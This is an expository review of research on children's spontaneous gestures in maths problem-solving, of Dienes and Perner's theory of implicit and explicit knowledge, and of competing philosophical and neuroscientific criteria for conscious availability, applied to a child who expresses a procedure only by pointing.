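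In the second experiment, with 70 children, the experimenters told some to gesture and others not to, then gave them all a lesson. On the final test, according to Jarrett, the children who had gestured solved an average of 1.5 more problems than those who had kept their hands still. This comparison cannot show whether gesturing helped or suppressing gestures hurt. Holding one's hands still takes some effort, and Alibali and Kita (2010), in *Gesture highlights perceptually present information for speakers*, cite two studies in which people who were not allowed to gesture while explaining a maths problem remembered less of what they had memorised beforehand. Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow (2007), in *Gesturing makes learning last*, found that children retained a new mathematical concept better if they had to gesture while learning it.

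Broaders and her co-workers interpret the new gestures as expressing knowledge the children already had. The children may instead have arrived at the ideas by gesturing. A girl who has to do something with her hands may put one under each 7 because the 7s are easy to point at, and only then notice that they are the same.

There is good evidence that hand movements can supply an idea. In a 2009 experiment that Goldin-Meadow describes, children aged nine and ten learned to say that the two sides of an equation must be equal. Some of them also learned a hand movement for problems such as 3 + 5 + 7 = __ + 7. They put two fingers in a V under the 3 and the 5, then pointed at the blank. A second group learned to point at the 5 and the 7, the wrong numbers to group, and a third learned no movement. The children who made the correct V did best on the test after the lesson. The teachers never expressed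 grouping in words or gesture, and during the lesson the children expressed it only with their hands. Yet many of the children explained grouping in words afterwards, and a statistical analysis linked these explanations to their success.

These children copied a movement that someone else had chosen and could then state a procedure. If copying a movement can lead a child to an idea, making up a gesture because an adult told her to might do so too. A new gesture is therefore weak evidence that she had the idea before she moved her hands.

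Other experiments show that gesturing affects which ideas people use. In *Spontaneous Gestures Influence Strategy Choices in Problem Solving*, participants had to predict which way a gear would turn. They could imagine each gear turning the next, or use a rule based on whether the number of gears was odd or even. Participants who were free to gesture were more likely to imagine the movement than those who were not.

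Alibali and Kita found that preventing children from gesturing also changed what they said. They gave conservation tasks to 50 children aged five to seven, and some of the children had to keep their hands in a cloth muff for the second half of the session. Their gestures showing features such as height or width fell from about four per child to 0.3. The children with muffs also talked less about what the objects in front of them looked like and more about things they could not see, such as how the objects had been before the experimenter moved them. What children express in gesture is therefore not fully separate from what they say.

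### Knowing that one is gesturing and knowing what one has shown

A man describing a car crash may not notice that his hands are moving. Or he may notice, but not realise that he has shown the car coming from the left, which he has not said. The abstract of *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning* calls children's spontaneous gestures "unwitting", which could mean either.

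The told-to-gesture experiments separate awareness of gesturing from awareness of what the gestures express. The children knew they were gesturing because they had been told to use their hands, and they still expressed strategies that they had not put into words. If they were unaware of those strategies, it was not because they hadn't noticed their hands moving. The children who learned the V-shaped gesture knew even more about their movements, since they could reproduce them exactly, but no one had told them that the V stood for grouping two numbers.

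People can also pick up information from someone else's gesture and put it into words without realising that it came from the gesture. Goldin-Meadow describes a 1999 experiment in which a narrator said "and she whacks him one" while punching the air. An adult who retold the story said "she punched Sylvester out", and did not realise that the narrator had never mentioned punching.

It is less clear whether speakers mean their gestures to convey anything. Garber and colleagues conclude that the meanings they assigned to the gestures were "the meanings the children intended". But the ratings show at most that a child had the idea, and she could have had it without meaning to express it. According to a theory that Alibali and Kita build on, people gesture when they imagine an action so strongly that they do not entirely hold back the movement. On that view, a gesture can reveal an idea that the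 speaker did not intend to communicate. Some of the children in muffs tilted their heads towards the objects or indicated them with their elbows. They may have been deliberately getting around the muff, or they may not have noticed what they were doing.

Goldin-Meadow writes that a child's hands can reveal what she knows "even if she does not know she knows it", but offers no test of what the child is aware of. In the same review, she gives several reasons why people might gesture something they don't say: the idea may be only half formed, the speaker may be unable to put it into words at that moment, or she may be uncomfortable saying it. Someone who is uncomfortable saying something usually knows what it is. Therefore, not all gestures that add to speech express ideas the speaker is unaware of, and the gesture alone does not show which reason applies.

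The obvious way to find out is to ask the speakers. An experimenter could stop a child right after an explanation and ask whether she had moved her hands, what she had pointed at and why. The experimenter would have to ask before the child saw any recording of herself. Otherwise she might work out what her hands conveyed by watching the video, as any observer would, and her answer would be weak evidence of what she had known while gesturing. Garber and colleagues videotaped the children's explanations, and Alibali and colleagues videotaped the students' descriptions, but neither team asked the speakers what they thought their hands had shown.

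## Which parts of a piece of knowledge must be explicit before it can be reported?

If an experimenter asked a child whether she knew what her hands had just shown, the child might say no for several reasons. The idea of adding all four numbers might have occurred to her without her connecting it to the problem on the board. She might have connected it to the problem, but only as a possibility. Or she might have believed it was right without being aware that she believed it. In 1999 the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner published a theory in Behavioral and Brain Sciences that distinguishes these cases. They argue that a piece of knowledge has several parts, that a person may represent some explicitly and leave the rest implicit, and that what she can report depends on which parts are explicit.

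The journal printed the theory with commentaries by other researchers, including one by Goldin-Meadow and Alibali on where gesture fits. Perner and Dienes (1999), in *Deconstructing RTK*, answered the commentators by building the theory up again from its simplest elements. (RTK is the "representational theory of knowledge", on which a person knows something only if she has a mental representation that spells it out. Perner and Dienes accept this for fully explicit knowledge only.)

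### From "cat" to "I know that this is a cat"

Suppose a woman's mind goes into one state when she sees a cat and another when she sees a lion. The difference between cats and lions is then explicit, because she has an internal state whose function is to vary with it. But if nothing in her mind represents which animal is the cat, the fact that this particular animal is a cat is only implicit. That fact put her into her "cat" state, and it has to be true for her to know what she does.

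Someone who represented everything would have a good deal more in mind:

| Part of the knowledge | What she represents when it is explicit | Words that would express it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Being a cat | "Cat" |
| Individual | The particular animal in front of her | "This" |
| Predication | That this animal has the property of being a cat | "This is a cat" |
| Time | That it is so now, whatever was so earlier | "This is a cat now" |
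| Factuality | That it really is so, and she is not just supposing or pretending it | "It is a fact that this is a cat" |
| Attitude | That the fact is something known, not guessed or wished | "It is known that this is a cat" |
| Self | That she is the one who knows it | "I know that this is a cat" |

Some tasks that seem to require more can be done by representing only the property. In a game where a player sees a series of pictures and names the animal in each, saying "cat" conveys that the current picture shows a cat. The player need not represent that fact himself, because the rules of the game link his word to the picture. The commentators Westerberg and Marsolek objected that he must at least represent that "cat" applies to the picture in front of him. Perner and Dienes replied that he could say whatever animal comes to mind first. He would usually be right, because the latest picture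 brought it to mind.

A person can also represent a property without representing its parts separately. Perner and Dienes cite a 1995 experiment in which Roberts and MacLeod taught people to recognise a category such as red triangles. People who had learned it with full attention could later pick out triangles as possible members on a display without colour. People who had learned it with divided attention were poor at this. They apparently had a single representation of red-triangle and could not use the triangle part on its own. A child could similarly know a procedure for equations as one routine whose steps she cannot separate.

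Some of the parts depend on others. To represent that she knows something, the woman has to represent what she knows, and because only facts can be known, she has to represent it as a fact. The fact here is that a certain animal has a certain property, so she also has to represent the animal, the property, and that the animal has the property. The dependence runs only one way. A child who holds a banana to her ear and says "this is a telephone" attributes a property to the banana without taking it as a fact that the banana has it. People also often state facts without thinking about their own knowledge of them.

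Dienes and Perner call this a partial hierarchy, and commentators looked for exceptions. Barber describes a variant of the naming game in which the player sees several individuals, one of them highlighted, and says which individual is the highlighted one. The player represents the individual, but not the property of being highlighted. Perner and Dienes accept the example, but answer that highlighting is less a property of the individual than a way of directing the player's attention to it. They add that the player must still represent some property to tell that individual from the others.

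The man who cannot recall his neighbour's name is a harder case. He knows that he knows the name, so he seems to have the attitude without the content. Perner and Dienes distinguish what he knows in the long term from what he can produce at once. In the long term, he has an explicit representation of the name, so the hierarchy holds. At this moment, thinking "I know her name" does not amount to knowing the name, just as thinking "he knows her name" about someone else would not. In this theory, then, explicitness is required for report, but a person can have a fully explicit representation of something and still be unable to report it.

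### What an honest report takes

To report that an animal is a cat, a person must pick out the animal, say something about it, and put this forward as true, so saying the right word is not enough. If only the property is explicit, a word may come to her, but she has nothing to apply it to. If predication is explicit but factuality is not, she can't distinguish telling someone about a cat from making one up. An honest report therefore needs both predication and factuality to be explicit. It does not strictly need the last two rows of the table, attitude and self, because "this is a cat" mentions neither knowing nor the person who knows.

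Zelazo and Frye pointed out that people can infer that they know something from its being a fact. Perner and Dienes agree, and add that this makes it difficult to detect knowledge whose factuality is explicit but whose attitude is not. Asking someone "did you know that?" prompts her to work out that she did. Perner and Dienes also adopt the controversial view that a person is conscious of a fact only if she has a thought about her own mental state towards it. On this view, an experimenter's question could make someone conscious of a fact that, a moment earlier, she had only represented as true.

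People also leave out things that are explicit by any standard. The commentator Michael Gorman argued that Alexander Graham Bell followed an "implicit confirmation heuristic" while inventing the telephone. Bell did not mention it in his notebooks, but Perner and Dienes remark that he may not have thought it worth writing down. Similarly, they say that people who think aloud in experiments report what they expect will interest the experimenter. Asking them directly might bring out the rest.

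### The calculator

Factuality is the least familiar item in the table, and Perner and Dienes illustrate it with a calculator. Given the equation y = 2x + 1 and x = 5, the calculator displays 11. Given x = 10, it would display 21. Its output follows the rule, but nothing in it represents the rule or the answer as a fact, so it cannot represent 12 as a pretend answer or attach a level of confidence to 11.

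Someone who pretends that the answer is 12 uses 12 in the game while still believing that the answer is 11. A calculator can treat a number in only one way, so it cannot represent 12 as pretended and 11 as true. Rating one's confidence in 11 also requires treating it as an answer that could be wrong.

Neither ability is a foolproof sign. A manufacturer could make the calculator print "99% certain" after every answer, and it still could not distinguish facts from suppositions. Perner and Dienes say that a mental marker makes factuality explicit only if it has the appropriate effects, which presumably include keeping a supposition from guiding behaviour as a fact would. A lack of pretence also doesn't prove that the capacity is missing. Children with autism rarely play pretend games, but Perner and Dienes say this may be because they see no point in them.

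Perner and Dienes also disagree with Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who suggest that an infant might pretend just by putting an idea into a separate mental "box" for possibilities, without knowing that she is pretending. Perner and Dienes answer that people do many things without being aware of their reasons, but never seem to pretend without being aware of it. They conclude that anyone who can separate fact from fiction knows, at least minimally, which is which. They base this conclusion on introspection and on the intuitions of developmental psychologists such as Piaget, who remarked on the infant's "knowing smile".

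### Does the implicit part do anything?

Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) raise a more basic objection, that the theory leaves implicit knowledge with no effect on behaviour. They argue that Dienes and Perner explain every observable effect by positing a representation just explicit enough to produce it, so anything that affects behaviour counts as explicit in some respect.

Perner and Dienes reply that the implicit part is also a cause, but it lies in the environment. The woman says "cat" and smiles, instead of saying "lion" and running, because of her internal state. She is in that state because of a particular cat on a particular wall, and her smile is appropriate only because the cat is there. The theory separates causes that lie in the surroundings from those that lie in distinctions the person draws.

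This answers the charge as worded but concedes much of what lay behind it, because only the explicit parts of knowledge have effects inside the person. On this theory, saying that implicit knowledge guided a child's finger means that something explicit guided it, perhaps the bare idea of adding everything, while other parts of the knowledge were missing from her mind. Jiménez and Cleeremans prefer to say that practice can tune pathways in the brain without producing any representation. For Perner and Dienes, a tuned connection is a representation if its function is to track how two things go together. It can also misrepresent them, for instance if a poor view in the dark repeatedly triggers the wrong response. The two sides disagree here mostly about how broadly to use the word "representation".

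The psychologist Leslie Smith criticized the top of the hierarchy. Dienes and Perner had listed four conditions that a representation must meet to count as knowledge, starting with accuracy. In *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, Smith (1999) argues that the list conflates two standard philosophical accounts of knowledge, and that the theory's claims about implicit and explicit knowledge fail as a result. Perner and Dienes answer that they were showing how the two accounts correspond, and that their distinction would hold under a different definition of knowledge. They seem to be right about the lower levels, since whether a child connects an idea with the problem in front of her does not depend on what philosophers mean by "know". The definition might matter, though, to whether she represents herself as knowing it.

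Goshen-Gottstein's objection, from memory research, is more damaging because it challenges a prediction of the theory. If explicit knowledge contains all the lower levels, anyone who passes a direct test should have what an indirect test requires. He cited a patient whom John Gabrieli and four co-workers described in 1995. After damage to the right occipital lobe, the patient did normally on direct tests of memory for words but poorly on indirect ones. Perner and Dienes point out that the patient was impaired only in visual priming, the boost people get from having seen a word before. Priming by meaning and by sound was intact. In their view, the indirect test depended on how the words had looked and the direct test on which words they were, so the two tests drew on different facts.

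He also cited experiments in which people's success at recognising words from a list (a direct test) was unrelated to their success at completing the same words with letters missing (an indirect test). For example, if people complete 40% of all the studied words, they also complete 40% of the ones they recognise. The hierarchy seems to imply that they should complete a higher percentage of the words they recognise, since anyone who recognises a word has the lower levels as well.

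Perner and Dienes reply that theories with separate memory systems have the same problem, because they must also explain why the indirect test does not benefit from explicit memories. The reason must be that the two tests retrieve information independently. They point to ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's computer model of cognition, which has a single memory made of linked items called chunks. One chunk records that "hare" was on the list, and another links "hare" to its spelling. Since the model can retrieve either without the other, it shows as much priming for words it fails to recognise as for words it recognises.

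The reply works, but it narrows the hierarchy, which now applies to a single representation and not to everything a person has stored about a word. The hierarchy no longer predicts that someone who passes the direct test will pass the indirect one unless both tests use the same representation. Researchers often cannot tell whether two tests do until they see the results.

### Where gesture belongs

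Goldin-Meadow and Alibali used the hierarchy to classify gestures, and concluded that a hand movement has no fixed place in it. Both predication and factuality can be implicit if someone is only trying to get her hand to a target, but both are explicit if she points to indicate an object. Spontaneous gestures that differ from the accompanying speech fall in between, because the knowledge they convey is predication-explicit but factuality-implicit. On this view, the nine-year-old who points at four numbers represents adding all four as something that applies to this problem, but not as a fact.

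This would explain why she does not say it. An honest report needs factuality as well as predication, and she has only predication.

One argument that children's gestured ideas involve explicit predication is that these ideas often turn up elsewhere, for example in solutions the children produce later. Dienes and Perner said that explicit predication makes it easier for separate mental systems to share information. If an idea appears in both gestures and written solutions, it seems to be in a form that different systems can use.

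Perner and Dienes argue that an idea might control several kinds of response without explicit predication when no search for it is needed. A tune stuck in someone's head may lead her to hum and tap her foot, though neither depends on her representing what the tune is or where she heard it. Explicit predication becomes necessary, in their view, when one part of the mind searches for a particular kind of information held in another part with an unrelated function.

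Perner and Dienes think the ratings that Garber and colleagues collected are better evidence. Children gave higher ratings to answers from procedures they had only gestured than to answers from procedures they had not expressed. This suggests explicit predication, since the children were using the idea to evaluate something. Perner and Dienes think it also suggests explicit factuality, because a child who rates an answer treats it as more or less likely to be right, which the calculator cannot do. They contrast these children with those in Ted Ruffman's research, who looked in advance at the place where a story character would reappear but gave that place no chance when asked to rate it.

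Goldin-Meadow and Alibali can explain the children's silence, but they still have to explain how knowledge without factuality produced graded ratings. Perner and Dienes can explain the ratings, but if the gestured ideas are explicit in both respects, their theory doesn't explain why the children failed to report them. The cause would have to be something else, such as a missing word or the experimenter's question.

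### Which fact did the children rate?

In studies of artificial grammar learning, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. Commentators noted that a person's confidence in such a judgement is not direct evidence about her knowledge of the rules, since she might be sure that a string is correct and have no idea why. Perner and Dienes concede this elsewhere in their reply, and it weakens their case.

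Similarly, a child who marks 17 "Maybe Right" treats "17 is the answer" as a possible fact, but she need not treat "you can solve this by adding all the numbers" as a fact, or represent it at all. Even a calculator with a genuine measure of confidence in the answer 11 might not represent the rule y = 2x + 1. The child's ratings could still reflect knowledge of her procedure, but an experimenter would have to ask her about the procedure directly to find out.

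Perner and Dienes also describe how implicit knowledge can lead to a conscious preference. A person may prefer a shape because she has seen it before, and know that she prefers it, without remembering that she has seen it. If the children's ratings reflected only a feeling of familiarity, they would be preferences of this kind and would be little evidence about the status of the procedure.

The two tasks also concern different facts. A rating concerns whether an answer is right, while the question at the chalkboard, "how did you get 12?", concerns what the child did. She could represent it as a fact that adding all four numbers is a possible method without representing herself as having thought of it a minute ago. In Dienes and Perner's terms, these are two propositions, and each can be explicit or implicit independently of the other. Neither side of the exchange separates them, so the ratings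 could show that one is explicit while the children's silence was about the other.

### Making speakers aware of their hands

In one of two experiments that Goldin-Meadow and Alibali proposed, researchers would make speakers aware of their gestures. They predicted that the gestures would then stop conveying information that the speakers had not put into words. Perner and Dienes endorsed a slightly different prediction, that speakers would then gesture only knowledge whose factuality is explicit. They reasoned that people don't intend their gestures during maths problems to communicate, unlike when they point to answer the question "where?". Once a speaker realises that her gestures convey something, she will presumably gesture only what she is prepared to assert.

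The two versions are equivalent only if knowledge expressed in gesture but not in speech is factuality-implicit, as Goldin-Meadow and Alibali believed. If the ratings show that gestured ideas are factuality-explicit, speakers can keep gesturing them no matter how aware of them they are.

Eight years later, Broaders and her co-workers told children to use their hands, and the children produced more unspoken strategies. This appears to contradict the first version of the prediction. It is compatible with the second if the children thought the new strategies were correct or at least plausible, as many of the strategies were.

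But the children were not necessarily aware of their gestures in the relevant sense. Telling them to move their hands makes them aware of the movement, whereas the prediction concerns people who realise they are making a statement with their hands. The children may also have discovered some of the new strategies while moving their hands, and those strategies would not be evidence about the status of knowledge they already had. A closer test would be to tell children, before they explained, that the listener would treat everything they pointed at as part of the answer. If a girl who had pointed at all four numbers then pointed at only three, that would suggest she had never been willing to include the fourth in her answer. If she still pointed at all four, it would be worth asking her why.

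The other proposal was to track speakers' eyes as they worked on the equations. Goldin-Meadow and Alibali expected eye movements to express knowledge at a more implicit level than gestures do. Perner and Dienes were less sure. A child following a story has to look at the right place to see the character come back, so looking is part of how she deals with events. In a maths problem, her eyes might instead trace her reasoning, as her hands do, and then there would be no reason to class her gaze as more implicit than her gestures.

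### How knowledge becomes explicit

Dienes and Perner describe what people must represent to report something, but say less about how they come to represent it. Karmiloff-Smith's theory of representational redescription is mainly about that process. She holds that children begin to redescribe what they know only after they can do a task well, and that the original form of the knowledge remains available for when speed matters.

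The best-known illustration is an experiment that she and Bärbel Inhelder published in the 1970s, in which children tried to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a weight hidden at one end. Children of four or five often balanced all of them by feeling which way each block tipped. Children of about six or seven put every block down at its middle and failed with the weighted ones, which some of them declared impossible to balance. They did worse than the younger children because they had formed a simple theory, that things balance in the middle, and trusted it more than what they felt. Children of eight or nine succeeded again.

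In Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, the youngest children's skill looks like the calculator's kind of knowledge, which produces the right result without representing anything as a fact. The six-year-olds' theory looks factuality-explicit, since they used it to say which blocks could balance, although it is false and so strictly cannot be knowledge. Becoming more explicit can therefore make a child worse at a task for a while.

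Format separates Karmiloff-Smith's last two levels but plays no such role in Dienes and Perner's scheme. They say that what someone predicates of an object could be an image, so a child might represent, fully explicitly, that a problem can be solved *like this*, where "this" is a picture of sweeping one hand under each side. Karmiloff-Smith's scheme would put her at the secondary explicit level, conscious of the idea but not necessarily able to state it. For Dienes and Perner, she would meet the requirements for an honest report and lack only the words. The schemes differ little in her case, but they differ more over Karmiloff-Smith's primary explicit level, where knowledge has become explicit but is still unconscious. Dienes and Perner would have to say which parts of that knowledge are explicit before they could place it in their scheme.

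Alibali and Koedinger offered a simpler account of the same progression, using ACT-R. In their account, an idea begins as a weakly active chunk and becomes stronger with use. Speaking requires complex routines that a weak chunk may fail to trigger, while gesturing requires simpler and better practised ones. A child would then gesture an idea before saying it because gesture has a lower threshold, and the explanation would not depend on what she represents as a fact.

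Perner and Dienes found this odd and asked whether children really get more practice at gesturing algebraic procedures than at talking about them. This reply is not strong, because the well-practised routine could be pointing in general, which children have done since infancy. Their second, better reply is that if strength of activation makes an idea explicit, practice should always make knowledge easier to report. But people can often explain a skill while they are learning it and lose that ability once it becomes automatic. The typist's knowledge of the keyboard is an example, and it is about as strong as knowledge gets. A person can also distrust a procedure she has practised thoroughly, so strength and factuality must be different.

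Alibali and Koedinger also pointed out that people can state a theorem and then fail to apply it. Perner and Dienes answer that applying a theorem also requires seeing that it is relevant and knowing other things about the problem, so the failure does not show that knowledge of the theorem is implicit. Alibali and Koedinger's other difficulty was that some people's rules seem more implicit than others'. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, which follow y = 2x + 1, someone might notice that the difference between the two numbers grows by one each time, from 2 to 3 to 4. This rule is awkward to use on a pair that starts with 50. Perner and Dienes argue that it is only less general than the equation, and that a person can represent it just as explicitly. By the same reasoning, a child who can explain her method on one equation but not on the next may have a narrow explicit rule instead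 of a broad implicit one.

They also question whether redescription happens as often as it appears to. To turn a procedure directly into a statement, the mind would need a mechanism that picked out the right property so reliably that the result needed no checking. They see no easy way for this to happen with knowledge stored in the strengths of connections between brain cells. They suggest that when a procedure seems to become explicit, the person may have formed a second representation by guessing what she has been doing and testing the guess. For example, a child might notice where her finger had gone and come to say "I added all the numbers". Her statement could be true, but the idea that had guided her finger would be as implicit as before.

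## What must be true of information for it to be consciously available?

Suppose a child finds out what she has been doing only by noticing where her finger went. Whether the idea was consciously available to her before she looked depends on what availability requires, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about that. Some require that she be able to report the information. Others require that she be able to reason from it or act on it deliberately, or that many of her mental processes receive it. They also disagree about whether she must be using the information now or only be able to use it.

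### Report

In his 2025–2026 lecture course, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene limits his subject to "conscious access to a reportable content". He thinks researchers have to record introspection because it defines the phenomenon they want to study. For example, they might flash a word many times at the limit of visibility and sort the trials by whether the viewer reports seeing it. *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* also describes subjective reports as a "defining criterion" and recommends collecting one on every trial, perhaps on a graded scale.

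A report of this kind can be a mark on a scale of visibility rather than a sentence, but the mark has to describe the viewer's own experience. The children in the experiment by Garber and colleagues also used a scale, but they used it to rate answers, not their awareness of a procedure.

Information can be reportable without being reported. Naccache (2018), in *Why and how access consciousness can account for phenomenal consciousness*, describes access consciousness as limited to what we can consciously report to ourselves and to others. The word "consciously" makes this circular as a definition, but including reports to ourselves means that a report can be silent. A child could therefore have a reportable idea that she never mentions. A stricter standard that required her to say it would be easier to apply, but it would imply that the woman who answered "by bus" was unaware of her change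 at the station until someone asked about it.

### Broadcast

Dehaene explains why people can report only some information with a theory that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the late 1980s. Many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or judging where things are. At any moment, a single coalition of them sends its output to a global workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts the information to all the other processors. Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, in the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere. When information enters the workspace, activity there rises abruptly and sustains itself, which they call ignition.

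Dehaene illustrates the idea with a car's low-fuel light and asks why the driver is aware of it and the car is not. In current machines, he says, one program can have a piece of information without the others using it. A driver who notices the light can work out how far she can still go, plan a stop and tell her passenger. Dehaene thinks a machine could in principle make information available in the same way.

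This criterion requires information to be reaching many processes now, though not all of them have to do something with it. It doesn't require words or a deliberate response.

Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, call information preconscious if it could enter the workspace but has not. *Levels of processing during non-conscious perception* explains how preconscious information differs from subliminal information. To become conscious, a stimulus must be strong enough and receive attention. Masking a word with another image weakens it and can make it subliminal. A strong stimulus that arrives while the viewer is attending to something else is preconscious. It can influence her responses at several levels, but she can't report it until her attention is free.

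*Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* describes the resulting scheme as three sets of information: what cannot become conscious, what could if the person attended to it, and what she is accessing now. Workspace theorists call only the last set conscious. But if "consciously available" means that she could use the information, whether or not she is using it now, the second set, called preconscious, may qualify as well. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme suggest that people may already be experiencing preconscious information.

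### Readiness for use

Block regards the three kinds of readiness in his definition of access consciousness (for reasoning, action and speech) as together sufficient but not all necessary. (Stoljar reads the definition as giving only a necessary condition, which does not fit Block's wording.)

Block uses an imaginary patient to illustrate how readily available information must be. Real blindsight patients guess correctly only when an experimenter gives them a few alternatives. A patient with "superblindsight" would have learned to prompt himself, so that the thought of a horizontal line in his blind field simply came to him, as the solution to a problem might. He would say that he knew the line was there but did not see it. Block counts this information as access-conscious, since the patient can call on it without someone else drawing it out of him, though Block doubts that any such patients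 exist.

A real patient, the soldier Zazetsky, is closer to the pointing child. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria reported that Zazetsky had lost his memories of the years between childhood and his brain injury. They came out only in "automatic writing", and he learned about those years by reading what he had written. Block says this gave him the sort of access people have to a story about someone else. By the same reasoning, a girl who discovers her idea by watching her finger has access to it from then on, but this isn't evidence that she had access before.

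Being poised to use information also requires more than being disposed to use it. Block compares being poised to being on the verge of attacking. Stoljar points out that almost any belief or perception disposes people to do something, so a definition in terms of dispositions would make nearly all of them access-conscious. The woman who took two buses is disposed to mention that she changed buses at the station, but she may not be poised to mention it until a question brings it close to mind.

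Even readiness may not be enough. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagines someone who is picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works on philosophy. He could bring the philosophical thoughts to consciousness at any moment, but until he does, they are unconscious. Block responded to objections of this kind by replacing readiness with broadcasting in Baars's sense. Stoljar argues that this does not help, because information broadcast "for free use" is still information that someone could use. He would keep Block's original condition and add that the person must be ready because she is attending to the content.

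Burge objects to calling such thoughts conscious, but not to calling them available. The question about the child is whether she could use her idea, so his objection is less of a problem here than it is for Block's definition of consciousness.

### Global control

Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, a commentary on Block, proposes a similar criterion. Information is conscious in his sense when it is directly available to guide a wide range of behaviours, especially deliberate ones. He gives reasoning a smaller role than Block does, because people with impaired rationality probably do not experience less. He treats verbal report only as a rule of thumb for detecting availability.

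Chalmers says that information need not be in use to be available. Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. He thinks the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Chalmers replies that the information was available all along, but the person had not accessed it.

The word "directly" excludes anything a person can retrieve only with effort. So although the man in the street knows his neighbour's name and hopes to remember it by the evening, it is not available to him in this sense.

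Chalmers is looking for a property that always accompanies experience, and he welcomes counterexamples because they help him refine the definition. This is a reasonable way to find a correlate of experience, but it makes the criterion less useful in disputed cases. A researcher who is unsure whether the child is aware of her idea cannot tell whether to settle the question with the definition or treat the case as a possible counterexample to it.

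### A thought about one's own state

The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought that she is in it. Dienes and Perner, in *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, explain that on this view the thought must not come from an inference of which the person is conscious. Suppose a driver swerves and then thinks "I must have swerved because I saw that truck." He reached this thought by reasoning about what he had done, so it does not make his seeing conscious. Likewise, if a blindsight patient concludes from the experimenter's feedback that he must be seeing something, that conclusion does not make his seeing conscious.

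The criterion requires a thought that is occurring now, but no words or outward response. Dienes and Perner contrast this with knowing one's times tables, which a person can do while thinking about something else. They therefore apply the theory to thinking something with conviction, not to knowledge that someone could bring to mind if asked. On this criterion, information could guide a great deal of behaviour and still be unconscious because the person never thinks of herself as having it.

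A higher-order thought can also be wrong. According to Dienes and Perner, Rosenthal allows that someone may consciously experience being in a state that does not exist, as long as the thought seems to her to come directly. So a child might sincerely say she had been thinking of adding all four numbers even if no such idea had guided her finger.

### Information cut off from belief

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) asked how beliefs differ from information that helps to produce them. He called states carrying such information subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. For example, people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably by using stored information about their language, but they cannot say what rules they are applying.

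Stich finds two differences. People can normally become aware of what they believe and can say it when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous" (a phrase Block borrowed for his own definition), meaning that almost any belief can lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she comes to believe that the rule belongs, she can conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But she can't draw that conclusion if the rule is merely stored in the part of her mind that processes language, even if she relies on it whenever she speaks.

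Stich's account does not require a person to say a belief aloud or to be using it at the time. A paralysed man still has beliefs, because he would become aware of them if someone asked him the right questions.

One of Stich's examples closely resembles the rating experiment. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and most could not find any difference between the pictures. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks that such a question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for their mother's maiden name brings out a belief they already had.

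He reasons that the information about the pupils was isolated before anyone asked. It affected how attractive the girl looked and little else. A man who also believed that her earlobes were larger in the retouched picture would probably not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay with the same title as Stich's, describes a case in which one of the two differences is present without the other. Someone is disposed to judge that a rule of grammar holds, and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The rule is open to awareness but cut off from inference. The essay uses the case to test whether isolation from inference can distinguish subdoxastic states from beliefs. Stich relies on isolation to classify the Hess example.

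### Verdicts on the pointing child

The table applies each criterion to the child's idea of adding all four numbers, which she has expressed only in gesture. It also uses the ratings that Garber and colleagues collected.

| Criterion | What it requires | In use or usable? | Does her idea qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual verbal report | A statement in speech, writing or sign | In use | No | The procedure is in none of her six spoken explanations |
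| Reportability (Dehaene, Naccache) | The ability to report it, to others or to oneself | Usable | Unknown | The experimenter never asked about this procedure |
| Global workspace (Baars, Dehaene and Changeux) | Broadcast to many processes | In use | Probably not while she is speaking | The procedure she is describing is likely to occupy the workspace |
| Access consciousness (Block) | Readiness for reasoning and rational action; speech counts but is not necessary | Usable at once | Unknown | Her ratings might come from reasoning or from a sense of familiarity |
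| Global control (Chalmers) | Direct availability for many behaviours, especially deliberate ones | Usable | Possibly | It seems to affect both gestures and ratings, but researchers have tested little else |
| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | An unreasoned thought that she is in the state | In use | No evidence that it does | She could point and rate without thinking about her own thoughts |
| Belief, as opposed to a subdoxastic state (Stich) | Awareness when asked, and links to many other beliefs | Usable | Unclear | It has few known effects, and a question might create the belief |

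Only the top row has a firm verdict, and its standard does not depend on what the child could have said. Several of the other verdicts depend on facts that researchers could find out. The most important is whether a child who rated an answer was reasoning from the procedure or going by familiarity. Reasoning from the procedure would count in her favour under Block's criterion, whereas going by familiarity would make her like the men who preferred the retouched photograph.

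She also chose among four ratings, much as a blindsight patient chooses between "vertical" and "horizontal". She pointed without being prompted, but may not have done so deliberately. Neither the rating nor the pointing shows her using the idea for a purpose of her own. It would be better evidence of conscious availability if she could add all the numbers when a task called for it and refrain when it did not.

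Under workspace theory, the answer depends on what the girl is attending to while she speaks. Dehaene holds that people can consciously process only one mental object at a time and that any other has to wait. If she is attending to adding 3, 4 and 5, the idea of adding all four numbers could be preconscious, active enough to guide her finger but temporarily unreportable. She should then be able to report it once she stops attending to the other procedure. This would explain how she could leave it out of six explanations, since she would have been attending to another procedure each time.

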